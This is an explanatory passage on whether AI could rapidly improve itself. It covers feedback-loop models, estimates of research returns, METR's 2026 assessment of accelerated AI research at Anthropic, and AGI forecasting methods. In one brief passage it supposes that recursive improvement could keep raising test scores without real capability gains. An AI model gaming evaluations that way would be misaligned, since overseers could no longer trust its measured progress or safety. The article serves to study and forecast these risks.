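Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Whenever software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. If the first doubling takes two papers, the second six and the third 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers and the third 4.5, those doublings take 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

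The number r measures which of these patterns applies. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient. Each doubling of efficiency therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, and twice as many AI researchers are available to do it:

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

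When r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and when r is below 1, each takes more. The table shows the results for two starting speeds.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Efficiency after a year, if the first doubling takes 1 month | Efficiency after a year, if the first doubling takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
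| 0.7 | 35% longer | 46 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 | The same | 4,096 times | 4 times |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | Infinite after 9 months | 4.4 times |
| 2 | 29% shorter | Infinite after 3.4 months | 5.8 times |

The starting speed matters as much as r. If the first doubling takes six months, r makes little difference in the first year. Progress that starts fast and then slows can also stay ahead of progress that starts slowly and then accelerates. For almost three years, software with an r of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month stays ahead of software with an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of six months.

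Efficiency can't become infinite. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that a fixed set of chips can do, but they see no reason for that limit to be only slightly above human level.

They estimate that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months, and guess that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, efficiency would double about five and a half times in the first year. That is nearly three years of progress at today's pace, even though each doubling would take longer than the last.

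Davidson's fuller modelling gives a similar answer. He thought the most likely result was three years of AI progress in one year, and possibly as many as ten, according to 80,000 Hours. These forecasts rely heavily on judgement. One reader of Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, objected that half the inputs to one of its main estimates came from guesses by five AI company employees.

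### Estimating r from human research

Since people still direct AI research, Eth and Davidson estimated r from what human researchers have achieved. r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, when both rates are steady. For algorithms of all kinds, the median improvement on large problems was 28% a year. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson warn against taking this figure very seriously, because the number of programmers is a poor measure of the effort spent improving algorithms.

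Epoch AI's central estimates of r were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan within a set of limits), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI, but its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so r could be above or below 1 even there.

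They then adjusted the estimates. Better prompts, better tools and faster ways of running a model add to the gains from better training methods, which might double r. Measures of efficiency also leave out new abilities, and counting those might double r again. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. They lowered that range to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop with a fixed number of chips, because past researchers had more chips every year.

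The adjustments are rough guesses, but they determine the outcome. For example, halving the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 to account for a fixed supply of chips, without raising it for any other reason, gives 0.7, which means the feedback loop fades.

Measuring research effort is also difficult. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, first used the number of published papers on language processing, and their central estimate of r for language models was above 1. But this count omits papers on image recognition, which produced some of the ideas behind language models. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r.

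### Would AI researchers run out of chips?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if a company had a million AI researchers, most of them might be waiting for experiments to finish.

Ho and Whitfill calculated how much this matters using data on OpenAI from late 2022 onwards. Each year, the company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models' training efficiency improved about threefold. They estimated that companies spend two thirds of their research money on compute and one third on people. With those weights, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, which makes r just under 1.

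In their calculation, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips raises research effort by only 26%, because labour has a weight of only one third. Each doubling of software efficiency needs about 2.1 times as much effort as the last, so even with that 26% increase it takes about 64% longer. The shortage of chips affects whether the loop accelerates in the same way as dividing r by three would. That puts all their estimates of r below 1, including the ones based on papers.

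That calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between chips and researchers. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort, and an explosion is possible only if a constant number of human researchers could already make progress accelerate. Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider that condition implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

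Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity by looking at how much compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek used per employee as wages and compute prices changed from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. On this evidence the elasticity is about 2.6, so more researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips.

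The second calculation assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's best model. Each operation became cheaper, but models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as people do when something essential becomes more expensive. The estimated elasticity is about −0.1. Negative values are impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

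The two estimates differ because one is based on chip operations as the useful input, which became cheaper over the decade, while the other is based on frontier-sized experiments, which became more expensive.

Neither result is secure. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, which would mean its experiments used about nine times as much compute as those runs. The assumption could badly distort the second estimate if the true ratio changed over the decade, but not if it was constant at some other value. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

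Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which gives some support to those who expect an explosion. Eth and Davidson add that abundant AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, catch errors before running them and stop unpromising runs early. These AI researchers could also work on prompts and tools, which need little compute to test.

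More efficient software also reduces the compute any given experiment needs. But Whitfill and Wu point out that it makes the company's best model more powerful too. If experiments have to scale up with that model, the same chips can run no more of them than before.

Gundlach and colleagues found that many past improvements worked only in large models, which is a reason to doubt that small experiments will be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers expected to have more compute every year and so looked for methods suited to large models. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different methods.

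Training time is another obstacle, since a leading model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest that if software became 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of ten to train a better model and the remaining factor of three to finish in a third of the time. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

### From feedback to self-sustaining acceleration

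People who argue about "recursive self-improvement" often mean different things by it. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham report that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, some for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some only for research that AI does entirely by itself. Recursive self-improvement has been happening for years by the first definition but hasn't started by the last.

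Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and separate four ideas:

- A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs become inputs to its later development, as happens with almost any technology.
- AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements as well as human researchers at the same cost, even if companies still employ people.
- Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips.
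- An intelligence explosion is growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.

With an r of 0.7, for instance, AI research could be fully automatable without self-sustaining acceleration.

Their paper builds a series of models. In the simplest, people improve algorithms, and existing algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find. The next model adds AI that helps with research, which creates a feedback loop. They calculate the loop's strength by multiplying the effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities by the effect of those abilities on research, so the loop is weak if either effect is weak.

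Other models include reasons the feedback loop might weaken. Research may run short of human judgement, chips or data, or AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose two stages of training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage eventually needed no compute, training would still use half as much as before. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall, a pattern called a growth spurt.

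They also distinguish narrow from broad abilities. AI might become extremely good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results, while improving much more slowly at managing people or treating patients. AI research would then accelerate more than the economy. But a narrow system might discover a much better way for models to learn, which could quickly make them more capable at everything.

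The last model adds the economic feedback loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips and data. This loop could sustain acceleration even if the software loop faded, but it would take longer. 80,000 Hours says that people who consider chips and robots the main feedback loops expect the resulting changes to take 5 to 20 years, while those who emphasise software expect an intelligence explosion to take 3 to 12 months.

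Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate whether acceleration is self-sustaining now. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, and they measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where tripling effective compute adds about seven points. For acceleration to sustain itself, seven extra points must at least triple research effort, so each point must increase it by at least about 15%.

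Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI made the company's researchers four times as productive over that period, which the economists consider very likely too high, their productivity rose only about 9% per point. The economists conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

This conclusion depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that efficiency has grown sixfold a year, which would lower the threshold from 15% to about 9% if everything else stayed the same. A newer estimate of tenfold would lower it to about 7%. The same productivity figure would then put the loop at or above the threshold. Whitfill and Cunningham say in their METR note that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

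### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against Good's conclusion on more general grounds in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that its defenders have mostly offered assumptions about growth. David Chalmers's 2010 defence, for instance, assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

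Thorstad's main objection to that assumption is that good ideas get harder to find. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The best reply to Thorstad also comes from the history of chips. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. That is about 20 doublings of output from just over four doublings of annual investment. Davidson, who uses cumulative spending, estimates that r for computer hardware is between 5 and 7. Ideas did get harder to find, so progress would have slowed with a fixed number of researchers, but it would have accelerated if each improvement in chips had brought a matching increase in researchers. Thorstad's evidence therefore shows that r is finite, but not whether it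 is above 1 for AI software.

He also argues that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical limits end every period of rapid growth. Genewein and colleagues cite him for the view that sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, is a strong assumption. They agree that growth in finite systems usually slows long before it becomes infinite, but nobody knows when that would happen in AI research. Eth and Davidson note that developers will probably train the first fully automated AI researchers with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs while growing up. If so, AI could become much more efficient at learning before it reaches the level that humans show is possible.

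Thorstad's remaining objection is that a millionfold increase in efficiency might make AI much less than a million times as intelligent. Exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, as with the ratings of chess programs. Ho and Whitfill raise a related problem with models that count AI researchers but ignore how intelligent they are. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would contribute little to science. Ho and Whitfill don't know whether accounting for intelligence would raise or lower r. Greater intelligence might make researchers far more productive, but AI's intelligence has probably grown more slowly than effective compute.

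This is a good reason not to treat a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of intelligence. But a very large number of fast, human-level researchers could still change the world, even if none of them were superhuman. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is therefore a strong argument against being confident that an intelligence explosion will happen, but a much weaker one against preparing for a moderate chance of it.

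### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

An accelerating software loop is only one way to get from AGI to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four, which could all happen at once.

| Route | How it might lead to superintelligence | Main sources of friction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more compute and data to build larger models and run more copies | Shortages of good data, money, energy and chips; slow movement of data between chips |
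| New methods | Researchers find designs that learn better than today's models | Breakthroughs are unpredictable; research gets harder |
| Groups of agents | Many AGIs divide up work and achieve more than any one could alone | Coordination costs; identical copies may gain little from specialising |
| Recursive improvement | AI improves the AI that does the next round of research | Research gets harder; experiments take time; progress becomes difficult to evaluate |

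The last route can work without better code, because AI can also produce better training data. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself and learning from the games, while its design stayed the same. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture, in which each generation learns from the books and tools of the last. Groups of agents might also improve by specialising, which would free resources for a larger group that could specialise further. Humans have gained enormously from both processes with little change in their genes.

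One possible friction, which the paper calls the abstraction barrier, would affect several routes. Today's models learn mostly from human writing, so they learn human concepts. If they can't form new concepts from raw data, each model might remain near human level however much text its developers supply, though large groups of them might still surpass human organisations. Learning from direct interaction with the world might remove the barrier, but that could require a new method.

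The "evaluation problem" is especially serious for recursive improvement, because an AI that proposes a thousand changes to its successor needs a way to tell which ones help. A computer can check whether a program runs faster or a mathematical proof is valid, but there is no comparable test for general intelligence, and people may be unable to judge work that is better than their own. Without a reliable way to measure progress, recursive improvement might stall, or keep raising test scores without making AI more capable. AI could help write and mark new tests, but someone would still have to establish that the tests measured the right thing and that the new system was safe.

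Governments or companies could also deliberately slow any of the four routes, perhaps after an accident or a public backlash. Genewein and colleagues expect economic and international competition to create pressure against this.

A serious obstacle on one route would not necessarily stop progress, because developers could take another. If making models larger stopped improving them, for example, developers would have more reason to look for new methods, and AI that was already good at research could help.

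## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much AI already adds to research, and AI companies hold most of the evidence on that. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to study this at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3, and some of the team disagreed with the majority. The report led several forecasters to move their dates earlier.

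METR had thought a clear acceleration was unlikely. Research gets harder as it advances, and much past progress came from growing compute, so going faster should normally require a large increase in some other input.

### What METR could see

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, efficiency gains, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents, and they held about 15 interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that they neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models themselves.

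METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access.

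### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated that they rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it. It dated unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redrew the chart, puts the later rate at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

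The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

Estimates of the acceleration depend heavily on whether they include unreleased models. Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Three of these finished training between July and October. Zvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could still have seen a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

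### A faster trend or a single jump?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks much of the change is a one-off jump, because Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models and larger runs usually bring such a gain. Allowing for that jump, he estimates that progress sped up about 1.4 times, according to 80,000 Hours. With an earlier pace of 15 points a year, a jump of about eight points would produce this result, because the remaining 21 points gained in the past year are 1.4 times 15. dprkay also found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the chart well.

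A steeper slope implies another 29 points next year, while a jump would have to happen again to add as many. METR thought the newest unreleased models made a lasting change more likely.

METR's estimate of the acceleration also falls, to 1.4 times, when it includes models from every developer instead of only Anthropic's. Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow period, or may have tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals did. If its earlier pace had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the current 29 would be an acceleration of only about 1.45 times. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

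The blogger nostalgebraist gives a more specific version of the catching-up explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's best models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. The pace of Anthropic's best models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so Anthropic may have had the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, Anthropic's progress should continue at the new pace without speeding up further, which the next year of scores should help to test.

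| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) | Public and redacted evidence |
| METR, main index estimate | 1.9 times | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
| METR, other assumptions about difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Anthropic's models |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 times | Models from Anthropic and its competitors |
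| dprkay | 1.63 times, plus a jump | METR's chart, with Mythos as a one-off gain |
| Ord, in 80,000 Hours | 1.4 times, plus a jump | METR's chart, allowing for Mythos's larger training run |

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion. It was the main part of the analysis that Anthropic allowed METR to publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

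### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

Anthropic's training compute grows every year, as it did before October 2025, and steady growth would have kept progress at about its old pace. Compute could therefore explain the faster progress only if its growth had also sped up. METR saw Anthropic's compute figures and was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. That seems to conflict with Ord's point about the size of the Mythos run, but outsiders can't check which is right because Anthropic doesn't publish each model's training compute.

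METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but 80,000 Hours reports that these can't explain why it has lasted. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this figure very uncertain. Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on a figure. If METR's guess is right and progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

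The timing fits METR's explanation, since the trend changed around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Interviews also suggested how AI was helping. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now they try many more. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Most of this was AI assisting people. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic reports that Claude did almost none of the company's research from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people supervising.

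METR also looked for anything likely to stop progress within 12 months. It found no strong sign that Anthropic would run short of algorithmic ideas, training data, or compute for experiments and training. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the details.

### What the public can't check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

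Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that helping competitors go faster would increase the risks that worry METR (statement in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That concern is reasonable, but Anthropic also has commercial reasons to keep the details secret.

The size of the acceleration matters for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had said it would have stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by the time it met the threshold.

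In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in a private version of the same document Anthropic called it plausible that it had passed that point, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Early in November Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed that threshold.

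### Why self-reports are weak evidence

Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026. That is double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People voted by clicking an emoji, and METR treated the result as very weak evidence.

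METR (2026) had already criticised a more formal staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR added that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with sixteen experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards they believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

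The AI tools in that trial are now long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant. They thought tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, but the tasks took 1.19 times as long, an error of about 1.5-fold. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce a 12-fold gain to eightfold, so such an error can't by itself explain the difference between the Slack polls and METR's estimate of overall progress.

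METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but reported in February 2026 that the results were unreliable (METR, 2026). Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI. These developers probably gain the most from AI, so leaving them out makes the measured benefit too small. Their refusal suggests that they find the tools valuable, but it doesn't show how much faster they work with them.

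Outside estimates were also far below the staff's. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering by about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, and by 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic soon afterwards.

Counting lines of code avoids the problem of faulty self-assessment but can mislead in other ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had AI agents. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity instead of quality. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that standard economic models still imply that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher achieves, though others at METR disagree.

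In a simple model, eight times as much code could double research output. If programming has a weight of one third in research output and the rest of the work doesn't change, output rises by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If half of it were padding, output would rise by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

### Faster work and faster progress

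Suppose a researcher spends four weeks of a ten-week project writing code, four waiting for experiments to run, and two planning and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project still takes 6.3 weeks, a speedup of about 1.6 times. With instant coding it would take six weeks.

AI that speeds up every part of a researcher's job would do more, but the company would still need chips for its experiments. If labour has a weight of one third and compute two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assume, making everyone 12 times as productive multiplies total research effort by 12^(1/3), or 2.3. Better algorithms also supply only part of AI progress. If they supply 45%, the lower of the two shares calculated earlier, models would at first improve about 1.6 times as fast.

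On these assumptions, even a true 12-fold gain would not double the pace of progress. If METR is right about both the doubling and its main cause, AI must be helping researchers get more from their chips, or algorithms must matter more than the example assumes. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated recent progress supports the second possibility.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how ambiguous claims about AI productivity gains can be. Anthropic had suggested a fourfold gain from an early version of Mythos. Read literally, this could mean that AI helped the company as much as if every technical employee had worked four hours for each hour they actually worked. It could also mean that some tasks take a quarter as long, which is a much smaller claim.

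### Evidence outside Anthropic

Researchers can also look for acceleration in public records, which outsiders can check without a company's permission. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined how often people make discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, to see whether language models had raised the rate. But the number of discoveries also depends on how many people are looking and how hard the remaining problems are.

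Mathematics has since provided striking examples, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, which Zvi's *AI #196* discusses. AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't accelerated much in the same period, which is one reason METR thinks its index may understate real progress. But proving theorems differs from training better models, and mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for a training run.

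The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to AI research. In April 2026 METR sorted the improvements to the speedrun's record by whether people or AI agents had contributed them. If the agents' share grew, that would show that AI was doing more of the work. It would show that research as a whole had sped up only if the record also fell faster than people alone could have managed.

The figures OpenAI and Google have published on their agents' research tasks measure what AI can do, not how fast research is moving. Naam compared those figures with forecasts but used little data from Anthropic because the company had not published comparable detail.

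OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows an even sharper acceleration, but the company credits research and compute more than automation. Faster progress at an AI company therefore does not by itself show that AI is the main cause. OpenAI has asked other companies to publish the same measure. This would let outsiders compare the companies' rates of progress, but they would also need data on compute, staff and experiments to isolate AI's contribution.

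## How do forecasters combine the evidence into a date?

Several forecasters changed their dates because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. To turn such a finding into a date, a forecaster needs a forecasting model, which is a set of assumptions about what AGI requires and how quickly developers are approaching it. These models range from simple ones that leave out how AI works to simulations of AI research with dozens of adjustable numbers, called parameters.

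### Counting years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to work out what someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive. Once a year, this person heard only how many people worked on AI, how much compute they used, and whether they had built AGI yet. Forecasters call this approach an outside view because it relies on how comparable efforts have gone and ignores the details of AI research itself.

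Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If something has failed to happen in n tries, the rule gives it a 1 in n + 2 chance of happening on the next try. By 2020 AI researchers had failed for 64 years, so the rule gave AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving the next year and about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036.

But with no tries at all, the rule gives a chance of one half. Someone applying it in 1956 would have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability, which is absurdly high. Davidson therefore allowed the starting chance to vary. In his preferred version,

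chance of AGI in the next year = 1 ÷ (X + n)

where 1/X is the chance in the first year. The total chance reaches about 50% after X years. To choose X, he considered how often other efforts succeed, such as attempts by a serious scientific field to build an ambitious but feasible technology. He favoured values between 100 and 1,000. With X at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%.

A "try" can be a year, or it can be a fixed percentage increase in the total work researchers have done or in the compute used for the largest AI systems. Research and compute have both grown quickly, so measuring tries by either one gives many more of them in the same period than counting years does.

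| What counts as a try | Chance by 2036 with a low starting chance | With a central starting chance | With a high starting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combined these versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18% by 2036. The starting chance affects the answer more than any other input, and choosing it takes a lot of judgement.

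The exercise shows that decades of failure are weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. Anyone using this method who gave it much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have thought, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

The method's main weakness is that it ignores what AI can already do. With X at 300 and years as tries, it puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4% in 2020 but under 3% at the end of 2026, because it counts the six years that included ChatGPT and later advances only as years without AGI.

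### Taking the target from the brain

To turn AI's progress into a date, a forecaster needs some idea of how far AI has to go. In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra used the human brain to gauge that distance. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, then lowered the figure for each later year to account for better algorithms. She also projected how much compute the biggest spender could buy each year as prices fell and budgets grew. In her model, transformative AI becomes affordable once that spender can buy enough compute to train it.

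The first step, estimating how much compute is needed, is the hardest. As Epoch AI explains, Cotra treated the brain as proof that the compute that "trained" it can produce general intelligence, but there is no single obvious way to count that compute. She used six estimates, or anchors, including one that counts the computation a brain does while a person grows up and one that counts all the computation nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved. She left a 10% chance that all six were too low. Her median date was about 2050, with a 10% chance by 2031. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036.

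*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra predicted spending and chip prices well but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She put it at about 30% a year, while later estimates are around 200%. Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this part. Her main evidence was an old image-recognition task on which the compute required had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards transformative AI because researchers can't work on it as directly as on a narrow task with a clear test. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the image-recognition task.

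An error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress can shift the forecast by years when the required increase in compute is large. Suppose transformative AI needs ten billion times the effective compute of GPT-3, the best language model of 2020, and physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year. Developers would get there in about 15 years if algorithms improve 30% a year, and in just under ten if algorithms improve 200% a year.

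Using better growth rates doesn't address the objection that the brain comparison is only an assumption. Evolution and AI training are very different processes, and nothing guarantees that they need similar amounts of compute. Even people who accept the comparison can get very different dates. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used a comparison with the brain to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. *Bio Anchors*, a page of excerpts from an earlier review of Cotra's report, paraphrases Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that such estimates have never worked. It also paraphrases his prediction that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another estimate that puts AGI 30 years away.

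### Adding feedback

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at a pace that doesn't depend on how good AI has become. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model keeps a brain-based estimate of the compute AGI needs, but divides AI research and chip design into many tasks that AI gradually takes over. As AI does more of these tasks, more research gets done and effective compute grows faster.

This model originally gave a date of 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Astral Codex Ten reports the date as 2043, ten years earlier than in the version without feedback. With newer data on compute and algorithms, the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, takes the same approach to AGI's compute requirement and gives 2034.

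Besides the brain estimate, the user has to guess how much more effective compute it takes to get from AI that can do 20% of the tasks to AI that can do them all. At recent growth rates, developers would need about two years to close a 100-fold gap and about four to close a 10,000-fold gap, even without feedback. A wider gap delays full automation, but it also gives partial automation more time to speed up progress.

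### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a model that replaces the brain with METR's time horizons. It has five main milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace an AI project's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Do all AI research, with judgement as good as the top human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the project's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one |
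| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The model has three stages, the first of which ends with the Automated Coder. To date its arrival, users extend the time-horizon trend to the horizon they guess it needs. The model then adjusts that date for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

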